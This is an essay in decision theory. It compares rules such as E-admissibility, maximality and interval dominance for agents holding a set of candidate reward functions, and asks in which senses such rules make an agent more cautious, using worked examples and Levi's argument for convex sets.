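# Do decision rules that use a set of reward functions make agents more cautious?

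## Choosing when the reward function is uncertain

Most decision theory deals with agents that know what they value but not what will happen. A smaller literature deals with agents that are unsure what to value, or that act for someone whose values they know only in part. Such an agent can keep a set of candidate reward functions and use a decision rule to determine from that set which options it may choose. Whether this makes the agent more cautious depends on the rule and on what "cautious" means.

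An option is something the agent can do, and an outcome is a way things can turn out, described in enough detail to include whatever might matter. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives the example of an online shop whose customer wants a refund for a defective product. The shop can refund the customer at once, refuse, or ask for the product to be sent back for inspection, which costs 2 euros in shipping. Each outcome specifies how much money the shop gains or loses and whether it followed its returns policy. The outcome of each option depends on things the shop does not know, such as whether the customer is telling the truth.

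A reward function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Philosophers and economists call it a utility function. Since an option can lead to several outcomes, the agent multiplies the reward of each by its probability and adds up the results:

E(option) = Σ p(outcome) × R(outcome)

This sum is the option's expected value, and the standard advice is to take the option with the highest one. Suppose the product costs 10 euros and there is an even chance that the customer is honest (the probability and the scoring are invented for illustration). A reward function that counts only money gives −10 for refunding at once, 0 for refusing, and −7 for inspection, because the shop always pays the shipping and half the time also pays the refund. A second reward function gives 1 if the shop treats the claim as its policy requires and 0 if it does not. Refunding and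 refusing then have an expected value of 0.5 each, while inspection has an expected value of 1. Refusal scores highest under the first function, and inspection scores highest under the second. Learning more about the customer would not settle which function the shop should use.

### One average or a set

An agent can treat the reward function like any other unknown. It gives each candidate a probability, averages each option's expected values using those probabilities as weights, and takes the option with the highest average. Because expected value is a weighted sum, this is equivalent to maximizing the expected value of a single mixed reward function. With two candidates, the mixture is w × R1 + (1 − w) × R2, where w is the probability of R1. In a single choice, with nothing more to learn, the agent therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain of the mixture.

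Averaging reward functions requires a common scale. With equal weights on the shop's two reward functions, refusing scores 0.25 and inspection −3. If compliance with the policy counts for 100 instead of 1, refusing scores 25 and inspection 46.5, so the choice switches to inspection, even though the policy-minded reward function still ranks the options the same way. Probabilities do not have this problem because they always add up to one. Reward functions have no natural unit, so a result about sets of probabilities carries over to them only if someone has fixed how their units compare or if the rule does not need that comparison.

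The other response is to keep the candidate reward functions separate. The agent then has a set of reward functions, with no probability distribution over them, and a rule that selects one or more acceptable options from a menu. Benavoli and colleagues give an example with two utility functions and options that are points on a line. Option 6.8 scores 9.47 on the first function and 3.05 on the second, while option 2.8 scores 7.25 and 1.79, so the rule rejects 2.8 when comparing the two. Option 5.2 scores 9.1 and 8.88, which is slightly worse than 6.8 on the first function and far better on the second, so the rule keeps both. An equal-weight average of the two functions would pick 5.2. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) examines the general form, in which one option is at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on every function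 in the set. If each option scores higher than the other on some function, the two are unranked.

A single distribution always gives an answer, but the philosopher Isaac Levi held that it can be a clear-headed judgement to assign no definite probability, because on the available evidence a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (a 1985 passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*). Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, shows how an arbitrary number can determine a decision, using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet is best if the chance is below 2/5, another if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and a third if it is higher, so an agent that picks a number inside the range has in effect picked its bet.

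The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) also presents an argument from incomparability. If someone is indifferent between two goods, a small improvement to one should tip the choice. Often it does not, and the person is better described as undecided. The same article reports Levi's view that a set of distributions represents disagreement within a committee better than a single distribution does.

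Some defenders of the single distribution reply that to assign a probability of one half is to suspend judgement, and Elga argues against imprecise probabilities altogether in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*. Benavoli and colleagues take a middle position, in which a machine can use ordinary Bayesian methods and precise probabilities to learn that the person it serves has several utility functions and no fixed weighting between them.

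Most of these arguments are about belief in facts. The argument from arbitrariness seems to apply at least as strongly to reward functions, because we can learn a good deal about a coin from a hundred tosses, but it is much less clear what the shop could observe to learn how many euros its policy is worth. The arguments from incomparability and conflict within a group were already at least partly about values.

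### A running example

*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2003) compares decision rules on a problem with three options. The agent knows its utilities but is unsure which of two states of the world obtains. This section adapts the problem by replacing the two states with two reward functions, R1 and R2.

Option f is worth 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, option g is worth 0 under R1 and 1 under R2, and option h is worth 0.4 under both. The agent gives R1 a weight w and R2 the weight 1 − w, and considers every w from 0.25 to 0.75 reasonable. The reward set contains the mixed reward function for each of these weights.

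| Option | Under R1 | Under R2 | Value at w = 0.25 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.75 | Lowest value in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| g | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| h | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Option h is a hedge. It is tolerable under every reward function but best under none, since either f or g is worth at least 0.5 at every w. But neither f nor g beats h at every w, because h is better than f when w is below 0.4 and better than g when w is above 0.6. An averaging agent never chooses h. Its choice depends only on the mean of its distribution over w, and it chooses f if the mean is above 0.5 and g if the mean is below 0.5.

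The arithmetic is the same in both versions of the example, but the interpretation can differ. In the original, one of the states is true. With reward functions, w = 0.5 may express an even chance that R1 is right, or it may be a separate, complete view on which both concerns count equally. The adaptation also assumes that R1 and R2 share a scale. It includes their mixtures in the reward set, which Levi requires and his critics dispute.

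### Three senses of "more cautious"

In one sense, an agent is more cautious if its choice has **a better worst case** across the reward set. The hedge is more cautious in this sense because it guarantees 0.4, while either alternative guarantees only 0.25. Much recent technical work uses "cautious" this way, mostly for uncertainty about how the world works. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) describes encoding a belief as a convex set of probabilities and maximising the worst-case expected utility over it. In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) let the set of plausible models grow with the agent's uncertainty and shrink as it learns, so that its behaviour moves gradually from guarding against the worst case to ordinary reward maximisation.

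An agent can also be cautious in the sense that it is **more likely to keep to the default or to defer**. The default is whatever counts as not acting, such as leaving things as they are or shutting down. In *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, Simeone (2026) allows the actions to include abstaining, perhaps with a human taking over the decision, and "safe" actions whose utility is assured in every state that fits the observations. An agent can behave this way without a set of reward functions. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act directly, let a human switch it off, or switch itself off. If the robot is uncertain what the human wants and the human is reasonably rational, the robot gains by letting the human decide whether to switch it off.

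The last sense is **fewer permitted options**: a rule is more cautious if it rules more out.

These can differ, and the first two do in published work. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026) compares a "cautious rule", familiar from the economics of control, with a "do-nothing rule". In its toy models, the cautious rule keeps the worst-case risk bounded, often near the lowest attainable, and does substantially better than inaction over most of the parameter space. Under some conditions, however, doing nothing is the only rule that minimizes worst-case risk, so an agent concerned only with that risk would not act.

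How far the two senses diverge depends on what the default is worth, as a few extensions of the running example show (they are not in Schervish and colleagues). If the default is worth 0 under both reward functions, an agent that looks only at worst cases leaves it and takes h. Now suppose that the agent is already pursuing f, that continuing counts as the default, and that the agent switches only to an option that is better under every reward function in the set. It never switches, because g is worse than f when w is above 0.5 and h is worse than f when w is above 0.4. Staying with the default gives it a worst case of 0.25, when it could have had 0.4.

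Counting permitted options is an even less reliable way to judge caution. A rule that permits only options that are best under some reward function in the set allows f and g but forbids h. This rule is stricter than one that permits all three, yet the option it excludes, h, has the best worst case.

Greater uncertainty can also make an agent less cautious in one sense and more cautious in another. Troffaes notes that, under several rules that return a set of options, shrinking the set of probabilities leaves fewer permitted options. The same holds for reward sets, because a larger set contains more functions under which some option might be best. If the agent were sure that w lay between 0.6 and 0.75, only f would be best anywhere in the range. Widening the range to 0.25–0.75 permits g as well, so the agent has more options when it is less certain what to value. For Ganguly and Křetínský's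 agent, however, more uncertainty means a wider range of bad cases to guard against.

### "Admissible under every plausible reward function"

A safe agent could be described as one that takes only options admissible under every plausible reward function. This description has at least three readings, and they permit different options.

It may mean that the option is best under every reward function in the set (**optimal for all**). In the running example, no option qualifies, because f is not best when w is below one half and g is not best when w is above one half. An agent following this reading would need a further rule for such cases.

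One possible rule, **optimal for some**, permits any option that at least one plausible reward function ranks first. Levi calls these options E-admissible, where E stands for expectation. Here, f and g are E-admissible. An option can be permitted even if other reward functions in the set rank it last, as those with w below 0.4 do with f.

Or it may mean **better than the default for all**. Schervish and colleagues use a related idea. They call an option favourable if it is the only admissible choice when compared only with the status quo, which they set at a constant 0. All three options in the running example do better than that default under every member of the set.

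"Admissible" also has an older meaning, which Troffaes uses. In this sense, an option is admissible unless another option is at least as good in every state and strictly better in at least one. If we treat the two reward functions as the states, all three options, f, g and h, are admissible.

Suppose the default is worth 0.3 under both reward functions instead of 0 (again an extension of the published example). Options f and g can each fall to 0.25, so only h, the hedge, is better than the default under every reward function in the set. The better-than-default reading therefore permits only h, which is the only one of the three options that E-admissibility forbids.

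## Which options survive the set of reward functions

E-admissibility forbids the hedge h because no reward function in the set ranks it first. Other rules permit h, even with the same reward functions and expected values. The rules differ in how much agreement across the set they require before rejecting an option.

Write E_R(x) for the expected value of option x under reward function R. If y stands for any option on the menu and R for any member of the reward set, then x is:

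- **unanimously optimal** if, for every R and every y, E_R(x) ≥ E_R(y);
- **E-admissible** if there is some R such that, for every y, E_R(x) ≥ E_R(y);
- **maximal** if, for every y, there is some R such that E_R(x) ≥ E_R(y);
- permissible under **interval dominance** if, for every y, the highest value of x across the set is at least as great as the lowest value of y across the set.

E-admissibility and maximality differ only in the order of "some R" and "every y". An option is E-admissible if there is a single reward function under which it does at least as well as every rival. For an option to be maximal, it must do at least as well as each rival under some reward function, but that function can differ from rival to rival. De Bock (2020) writes both rules this way for sets of probabilities in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, and the formulas have the same form for sets of reward functions.

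In the running example, f is worth w, g is worth 1 − w and h is worth 0.4, with w anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Rule | Permits | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous optimality | nothing | f loses to g when w is below 0.5, g loses to f when w is above 0.5, and h always loses to one of them |
| E-admissibility | f, g | f is best from w = 0.5 upwards and g from w = 0.5 downwards |
| Maximality | f, g, h | no option beats another at every w |
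| Interval dominance | f, g, h | the highest guaranteed value is h's 0.4, and f and g can each reach 0.75 |

Maximality keeps h because h beats f at w = 0.25 and g at w = 0.75, but E-admissibility rejects h because there is no single value of w at which it beats both.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well under every reward function in the set and better under at least one. *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* (Bradley 2015) proves that whenever some option is unanimously optimal, the unanimously optimal options are exactly the undominated ones. Unanimous optimality is therefore redundant if we already have a rule that permits all undominated options, and it often permits nothing.

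### How the rules nest

Every E-admissible option is maximal, and every maximal option survives interval dominance. The first claim holds because an E-admissible option x is best under some reward function R* in the set. No rival scores higher than x under R*, so none scores higher than x under every function in the set.

For the second part, suppose x fails interval dominance, because the lowest value of some rival y is above the highest value of x. Then under each R,

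E_R(y) ≥ lowest value of y > highest value of x ≥ E_R(x),

so y beats x under every member and x is not maximal. Neither step depends on what the members of the set are, so the nesting holds for reward functions as well as for probabilities.

The six coin bets from Troffaes show that the three rules can all give different answers. Three of the bets are each best somewhere in the range of probabilities. Another pays 2.35 on either heads or tails. It is not E-admissible, because at every probability in the range some rival is worth at least 2.4, but it is maximal, because no single rival is better across the whole range. A further bet pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails. It is not maximal, because the chance of heads is at most 70%, and a bet that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails is better whenever that chance is below 75%. It still survives interval dominance, because it can be worth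 as much as 2.78 and no rival guarantees more than 2.35.

Ties can let a dominated option survive. Bradley compares two bets on a coin of completely unknown bias: one pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and the other pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all do. The ten-toss bet is worse at every bias except the two extremes, where the bets tie. Those ties make it E-admissible, and also maximal under the formula above. Bradley therefore uses a stricter version of maximality that rejects every dominated option, and suggests also applying it to the E-admissible options.

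The rules also differ in how much they depend on the scale of the reward functions. E-admissibility and maximality compare options under one reward function at a time, so changing the unit or zero point of one function doesn't affect them. Interval dominance compares x under one function with y under another, so it can be affected. Suppose x is worth 0.2 and y is worth 0.5 under both of two reward functions. All the rules reject x. Adding 10 to every value under the second function doesn't change its preferences, but interval dominance now keeps x because x's highest value, 10.2, exceeds y's lowest, 0.5.

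Scale also affects E-admissibility and maximality when the set contains mixtures of reward functions with limits on their weights. If we multiply every value under R2 in the running example by ten and keep w between 0.25 and 0.75, g is worth at least 2.5 and f at most 0.75, so only g is E-admissible or maximal.

### Adding lotteries to the menu

E-admissibility and maximality disagree about h when the menu contains only f, g and h. Suppose the agent can also toss a fair coin and take f on heads and g on tails. This lottery is worth

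0.5 × w + 0.5 × (1 − w) = 0.5

at every w. It beats h throughout, so h is no longer maximal.

The same thing happens in general. Schervish and colleagues report a theorem by the statistician Peter Walley that the E-admissible options and the maximal options are the same if the menu is convex (it includes every lottery over its options) and the set of probabilities is convex and closed (it includes its own boundary).

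When there are finitely many options and every lottery over them is available, the minimax theorem gives a short proof that if an option x is not best under any member of the set, some lottery beats x under every member. The proof uses a game in which one player picks a lottery and an opponent picks a member of the set. The player wins the lottery's value minus x's value under that member. Since x is never best, a player who sees the opponent's choice first can always win something. The payoff is linear in each choice, so by the minimax theorem the player can do just as well without seeing the opponent's choice. Some lottery therefore wins whatever the opponent picks, and so beats x under every member. The proof works for a closed and convex set of reward functions, but it can fail if the set leaves out mixtures of its members.

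Schervish and colleagues also show why the set has to be closed. Their example uses probabilities of three states of the world, which we can read as weights p1, p2 and p3 on three reward functions. The first option is worth 0.2 under all three functions. The second is worth 1 under the first function and 0 under the others. The third is worth −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 respectively. The third option does at least as well as the first only where p2 ≥ 2 × p1, and the set contains no weights with p2 above 2 × p1. On the boundary, where p2 = 2 × p1, the third option is best only if p1 is at most 0.2, and the set leaves out exactly those points. The third option is therefore never best, so it is not E-admissible. Yet no lottery over the other two options beats it everywhere, because each such lottery falls short somewhere on or near the boundary. If the set also included the point (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), all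 three options would tie there at 0.2, and the third would become E-admissible. The verdict under maximality is the same with or without that point.

Thornley's (2026) Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, gives an example in which a coin toss rules out a hedge much like h. In the example, you can choose a bet that saves 100 lives if some proposition is true, a bet that saves 100 lives if it is false, or an option that saves one life for certain. Your set of probabilities for the proposition includes some below 1% and some above 99%, so maximality permits saving the one life. Tossing a coin to choose between the two bets saves 50 lives in expectation at every probability, so maximality forbids the certain option once the coin toss is available.

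Thornley thinks it is wrong to save just the one life even without the coin, because at every probability one of the bets has an expected value of at least 50 lives. That seems right. But E-admissibility would also reject saving 49 lives for certain (a variation on Thornley's case), and the intuition that this choice is wrong is much weaker. Whichever bet the agent takes instead, some probability in the set gives it an expected value of less than one life.

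The replies to Thornley's essay raise two difficulties with the coin toss. Jesse Clifton points out a kind of dynamic inconsistency. The agent prefers the toss to the certain option, but knows that it will no longer prefer going ahead once the coin has landed. In the running example, the lottery guarantees 0.5 only until the coin lands. After that the agent holds f or g, each of which can be worth as little as 0.25.

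Another commenter argues that only an available lottery can count against an option. Thornley replies that choosing B still seems wrong if you remember once finding an option that was better than B under every probability but cannot remember what it was. The commenter shares this intuition but doubts that it settles the matter, because it relies on treating an option you cannot identify as one you could choose.

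### Larger sets permit more

Adding reward functions to the set can make more options E-admissible, and it never eliminates an option that already survives under E-admissibility, maximality or interval dominance. An E-admissible option still has a function that ranks it first, and a maximal option still has, for each rival, a function that ranks it at least as high as that rival. Under interval dominance, the added functions cannot lower an option's highest value or raise its rivals' lowest values.

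Widening the range of w in the running example shows this (the two narrower ranges are not in the published version).

| Range of w | Unanimously optimal | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.75 | f | f | f |
| 0.45 to 0.75 | none | f, g | f, g |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | none | f, g | f, g, h |

The less an agent knows about what to value, the less these rules constrain it, which is a problem for the idea that a set of reward functions makes an agent cautious. Under maximality, the hedge becomes permissible once the range reaches down to 0.4, but the rule doesn't require the agent to take it. Γ-maximin does require the hedge, and it usually selects a single option however large the set is.

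Uncertainty about rewards can make these rules permit more options than uncertainty about probabilities can. An agent that knows its utilities but nothing about the probabilities can still reject an option that does worse than another in every state. But if the set of reward functions contains both R and its opposite, −R, no option can beat another under every member, because any gain under R is a loss under −R. Maximality therefore permits every option. If the set is also convex, it contains the equal mixture of R and −R, which values every option at zero, so E-admissibility permits every option too.

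A commenter on Thornley's essay similarly found it "a bit awkward" that E-admissibility, which is meant to help clueless agents, gives them less guidance the more clueless they are. Thornley accepts that wider sets permit more actions, but still expects the rule to exclude many.

### Pairs of options or whole menus

The choice between E-admissibility and maximality matters mostly when some lotteries are unavailable. It then depends on whether an option can be unacceptable even though no single alternative is better than it under every reward function in the set.

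Bradley gives an example with three bets on a coin of unknown bias. One gains £10 on heads and loses £5 on tails, another does the reverse, and the third pays nothing either way. In a choice between the third bet and either of the others, both options are E-admissible. If all three are available, the third is not E-admissible, because at every bias one of the others has an expected value of at least £2.50.

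Bradley counts this against E-admissibility. If you would choose steak from a menu of steak and fish, and also from a menu of steak and chicken, then steak should still be acceptable when the menu has all three. Bradley calls this principle union consistency. Maximality satisfies it because it compares options only in pairs.

Schervish and colleagues see the same feature as a strength. Their example with the missing boundary shows that E-admissibility can distinguish two sets of probabilities that maximality cannot, because pairwise comparisons lose information about the set. But this difference depends on a single point, and it is hard to see why an agent should care about that point when deciding what to do. Bradley's three bets seem to support E-admissibility better, though Bradley draws the opposite conclusion. Whatever the bias of the coin, someone who declines to bet has passed up a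 better option, which can't be seen by comparing the bets in pairs.

The slides that Bradley presented with the paper list the axioms each rule breaks. The table gives the main ones.

| Axiom | What it requires | E-admissibility | Maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-domination | Reject every dominated option | Breaks it, through ties | Keeps it, in the stricter version |
| Contraction consistency | An option permitted on a long menu stays permitted when others drop out | Keeps it | Keeps it |
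| Union consistency | An option permitted on each of two menus is permitted on the combined menu | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| Mixing | An option permitted on a menu stays permitted when all lotteries over the menu join it | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| All-or-nothing | If new options push out one permitted option, they push out all of them | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Convexity | Any available lottery over permitted options is permitted | Breaks it | Breaks it |

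Bradley thinks only the first three demands are reasonable, and maximality meets all three. All-or-nothing suits an agent that ranks everything on a single scale, which an agent with several reward functions doesn't have. Convexity fails for a similar reason. Suppose one bet pays 2 if a coin lands heads and −2 if it lands tails, a second does the reverse, and a third pays 1 for certain. Each of the first two is the best bet at some bias of the coin, but an even lottery over them is worth 0 at every bias, so it is always worse than the third bet.

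The argument from mixing is harder to dismiss. Bradley asks why an option's being unacceptable on a larger menu should matter when choosing from a smaller one. A defender of E-admissibility can answer that the larger menu reveals a flaw the option already had. In the running example, the lottery beats h only because, at every w, either f or g already beats h.

De Bock shows how much depends on this disagreement. He starts from choices alone, without assuming that the agent has a set of probabilities. On his interpretation, rejecting an option means being convinced that some other option on the menu is better, though the agent may not know which. "Better" means that the agent would pay some positive price to swap. From this he derives conditions he calls Archimedean. Among other things, they require that adding the same payoff to every option leaves the choice unchanged, and that an option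 strictly better than the status quo stays better after some small enough amount is subtracted from it.

An agent that satisfies these conditions and a version of mixing must choose as if it used E-admissibility with some set of probabilities. An agent that satisfies these conditions and always chooses by comparing options in pairs must choose as if it used maximality. If an agent satisfies the conditions, mixing and pairwise comparison, it must have a single probability distribution and maximize expected utility. So anyone who accepts the Archimedean conditions and wants to keep a set of more than one distribution has to give up either mixing or pairwise comparison.

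De Bock's theorems apply to reward functions if the candidates share a fixed scale and the weights on them serve as probabilities. The theorems also require that the agent can choose from any finite menu of payoffs. For reward functions, this means that every combination of scores must belong to some conceivable option, which may not be true if two reward functions value closely related things.

### Whether maximality permits too much

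Bradley admits that maximality can be too permissive. With a guaranteed penny added, the ten-toss bet is still much worse than a £1 bet on a single toss at almost every bias of the coin. But it is a penny better if the coin never lands heads, which is enough to make it maximal. E-admissibility also permits the bet, because it is the best option in that case. Bradley therefore treats maximality as a necessary condition for a reasonable choice, but not a sufficient one.

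In *Should you go with your best guess*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) argues that beliefs should be indeterminate when the available information does not warrant a definite probability. DiGiovanni represents such beliefs with a set of probability distributions, and prefers one action to another only if it has higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Several entries in the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), an event on DiGiovanni's work, repeated the complaint that this kind of rule leaves far too much permissible.

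Part of the objection is that the edge of the set is usually vague. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026), posted under the name "unsharp", argues for rules whose outputs change gradually as the set changes, because a small shift at the edge can change which options maximality permits. In the running example, if w runs from 0.41 to 0.75, f beats h throughout and maximality rejects h. If the range starts at 0.39, h is permissible. Switching to E-admissibility only moves the abrupt change, since g becomes permissible when the range reaches down to 0.5.

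Defenders of maximality reply that the set may contain no further information for a rule to use. DiGiovanni, quoted by Thornley, argues that if the set fully describes what someone believes, it is unclear what further weights on its members would mean. Giving some members less weight than others would bring back the precise judgements that the set was meant to avoid. A commenter on the "unsharp" essay similarly questions whether anything beyond unanimity can be extracted from a set. This reply is good if the agent finds no member more plausible than another. It is weaker if the agent finds some members barely plausible, because the rule then ignores a judgement the agent has made. Bradley adds that when the uncertainty is moderate, rejecting dominated options will often be enough to settle the choice.

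It is also unclear how much E-admissibility would exclude in practice. Thornley argued that it rules out donating $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, because no amount of reflection could show that $5 was better than both $4.99 and $5.01. A commenter replied that this shows only that $5 is never the sole best option. If a cent makes no difference, all three amounts might tie for best, and an option that ties for best is E-admissible. Thornley conceded the point and asked instead whether reflection could ever make the donation at least tie for best among all available actions, which Thornley called "a much harder test to run".

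## Levi's requirement that the set contain all mixtures

E-admissibility rules out the hedge h when h is worth 0.4. Suppose we change the published example by making h worth 0.6 under both R1 and R2, and suppose the agent considers only two weights reasonable, w = 0.25 and w = 0.75. E-admissibility still rules out h, because g is best at w = 0.25 and f is best at w = 0.75, each worth 0.75. If the set also contains every mixture of the reward functions given by these two weights, h becomes permissible, because it is the best option from w = 0.4 to w = 0.6.

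Isaac Levi argued that the set must contain all mixtures of its members. He proposed E-admissibility in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974, reprinted in 2016) and developed it in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). In *Hard Choices* (1986), he applied it to people who have to act before they have balanced their competing values. He required sets of utility functions to be convex, as well as sets of probabilities. He did not extend this requirement to the menu of options. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999), he wrote that agents rarely have every lottery over their options available to them.

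### The argument for convexity

People's values often leave some options unranked. *Hard Choices* gives the example of Jones, who owes Smith money and can repay in cash, repay by cheque or not repay. Jones is committed to paying debts, so both forms of repayment rank above not repaying. That commitment doesn't settle whether cash is better than a cheque or make the two equally good. Several complete rankings fit Jones's values, and Levi calls the utility functions that represent these rankings permissible.

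The case for convexity concerns agents torn between two such functions. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) imagines George and Tony deciding what to do about the Iraq War. George prefers staying the course to a phased withdrawal, and a phased withdrawal to cutting and running. Tony's ranking is the reverse. The two men value the possible consequences the same way but disagree about how likely those consequences are, so they assign different expected utilities to the options. Levi held that the same reasoning applies when people disagree about values.

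If George and Tony want to deliberate without begging the question, each should rely only on what they both accept and suspend judgement about the rest, as they would if they disagreed about a fact. While they suspend judgement, neither can rule out the other's way of evaluating the options.

In a factual dispute, the two sides may agree that one of them is right, so they can suspend judgement between their views without considering a third. Levi denied that this holds for probabilities or utilities, because he thought such judgements are neither true nor false. Suppose George gave his own probabilities a chance x of being correct and Tony's a chance of 1 − x. Averaging them would give George a single new set of definite probabilities, so he would no longer be suspending judgement. Levi credits a version of this argument to the statistician L. J. Savage. If neither evaluation is a hypothesis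 that might be true, George and Tony are not limited to the two they started with.

Levi then accepts as a possible candidate any other evaluation that preserves every comparison George and Tony share, including comparisons between lotteries. A weighted average does this, because if both of them rate one option above another, so does any average of their expected utilities. Levi concludes that only weighted averages qualify. The running example shows why comparisons between lotteries matter. When h is worth 0.4, R1 and R2 both rate a coin toss between f and g above it, so a function that ranked h first would contradict a shared judgement. When h is worth 0.6, both rate it above the coin toss, and a function can rank h first without contradicting anything they agree on.

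The last premise is that every evaluation that could be permissible is permissible. Excluding a possible compromise would settle part of the question George and Tony meant to leave open. The set therefore contains all the weighted averages, which makes it convex.

The argument depends mostly on this last premise. Levi defends it on the grounds that standards of rationality should be as weak as possible and that a convex set rules out fewer evaluations. But the requirement is also an extra standard, since it forbids an agent to keep two evaluations without any in between. Levi also rejects maximality because he thinks its standard is too weak. He admits that disputes like this are hard to settle without begging the question.

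Someone can also have a reason to exclude the compromises. A person might be torn between thinking that promises to the dead are fully binding and thinking that they have no force, yet find it implausible that such promises have half the usual force. To use the comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a committee divided between two views need not include anyone who holds the average. Levi could reply that convexity only requires people to keep an open mind about the compromise view, but E-admissibility also allows them to act on any function they keep in the set.

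Levi (2007), in *Probability Logic and Logical Probability*, reports Duncan Luce's older objection that convexity makes probabilistic independence hard to describe. In an invented example, two coins land independently, and either both have a 0.1 chance of heads or both have a 0.9 chance. An equal mixture of these two distributions gives each coin a 0.5 chance of heads, but it gives two heads a chance of 0.41 instead of the 0.25 that independence requires. Levi replied that when probabilities are indeterminate, an agent can judge only whether one event is relevant to another. The objection has no direct counterpart for reward functions, which do not describe how events are related.

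### When a compromise is good enough

Levi also supports convexity by the compromises it permits. He gives staying the course a value of 1 for George and 0 for Tony, and cutting and running a value of 0 for George and 1 for Tony, which match the values of f and g in the running example. If a phased withdrawal is worth less than 0.5 to both men, Levi calls it second worst. It does not come first under any weighted average of their values, just as h does not when it is worth 0.4. If it is worth 0.5 or more to both, it is second best, and it at least ties for first when the two men's values are weighted equally.

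Without the mixtures, E-admissibility would reject a phased withdrawal worth 0.99 to each of the two people, because each has a favourite worth 1. This seems to be the best argument for convexity, since a rule for people in conflict should not prohibit an option that both consider almost perfect.

Levi's claim that, with a convex set, all three options are E-admissible whenever the middle one is not second worst is slightly too strong. If a phased withdrawal is worth 0.9 to George and 0.05 to Tony, it is not second worst by his definition, yet it does not come first under any weighted average. All three are E-admissible exactly when the middle option's values to the two men add up to at least 1. The middle option compares best with its rivals at equal weights, where each rival is worth 0.5, because shifting weight towards either man raises the value of his favourite at least as fast as it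 can raise the value of the middle option. When the middle option is worth the same to both men, as h is, this condition is equivalent to Levi's.

In his earlier paper, Levi gives two cases in which the middle option is to decline two opposite bets on a hypothesis. Every probability for the hypothesis is permissible. In the first case, each bet gains $55 or loses $45, and declining is not E-admissible, as with Bradley's three bets. In the second, each bet gains $45 or loses $55, and declining is best when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55. If the set contained only the probabilities 0 and 1, declining would not be E-admissible in either case.

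Maximality permits declining in both cases, with or without the intermediate probabilities. Levi counts this against maximality because the rule does not depend on how much the agent stands to gain or lose. Adding mixtures makes no difference to maximality because the difference in value between two options under a mixture is the weighted average of the differences under the two original functions. An option that is better under both is therefore better under every mixture. The same reasoning applies to unanimous optimality, and interval dominance is unaffected because an option's highest and lowest values always occur at the ends of the range. E-admissibility is therefore the only one of the four rules affected by adding mixtures to the set.

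Under E-admissibility, convexity allows the agent to choose the hedge but doesn't require it to. When h is worth 0.6 and the set is convex, the agent may choose h, but it may also choose f or g, each of which can fall to 0.25, so the worst case it may accept is the same as before. Judged by the number of permitted options, the agent has become less cautious, because it may now choose among three options instead of two.

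### Combining beliefs with values

An agent can be unsure about the facts and about what to value. Levi's **cross-product rule** combines every permissible probability distribution with every permissible utility function. Two distributions and two utility functions give four ways of calculating expected value, before adding any mixtures.

An invented version of the earlier online shop example shows the effect. One manager cares only about money and thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the customer is honest. The other thinks the chance is 0.1 and gives 10 points for following the returns policy, minus 2 for shipping if the shop inspects the product. Both want to refuse the refund, the first because refusing is the only option that costs nothing, and the second because refusing is worth 9 points, compared with 8 for inspecting and 1 for refunding.

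Under the first manager's probability and the second manager's values, refunding at once is worth 9, inspecting is worth 8 and refusing is worth 1. The cross-product rule therefore permits an immediate refund, which neither manager wanted. If the set of probabilities is convex, the rule also permits inspection, because inspection is best under the second manager's values when the chance of honesty is between 0.2 and 0.8. The shop then has three permitted options instead of one.

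Levi defends the rule by separating the grounds for belief from the grounds for valuing. How likely the customer is to be honest depends on the evidence, so a disagreement about the worth of the returns policy should not affect it. This argument is persuasive for a single agent that is unsure about both questions, but less so for two managers who only need to agree on what to do and already do. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish objected to Levi's position using cases where people differ in both beliefs and values, and he insisted in reply that the two are separable. He also accepted that the expected utility functions produced by all the pairs of a probability and a utility function need not form a convex set. His requirement applies to the probabilities and to the utility functions separately. This complication does not arise when the probabilities are fixed and only the reward function is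 uncertain.

Stephen Leeds, in *Levi's Decision Theory* (1990), more directly attacks the cross-product rule, which commits someone with a set of probabilities and a set of utilities to every combination of the two. Levi accepted this commitment, but Leeds agrees with Richard Jeffrey, who in effect rejected it. As Levi describes the problem, the rule's results depend on how the agent divides up the possible consequences.

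Two betting tickets illustrate this (the example is not from Leeds). One pays 1 if a certain horse wins, and the other pays 0.9 if it wins. The agent's probabilities for a win run from 0.25 to 0.75, and the first ticket is better at every one of them. Suppose the agent instead treats "owning the first ticket" as a single consequence, with a value anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, but still values the second ticket by its prize. The cross-product rule can now combine a value of 0.25 for owning the first ticket with a 0.75 chance that the horse wins. The second ticket is then worth 0.675, so it becomes E-admissible even though only the description of the consequences has changed.

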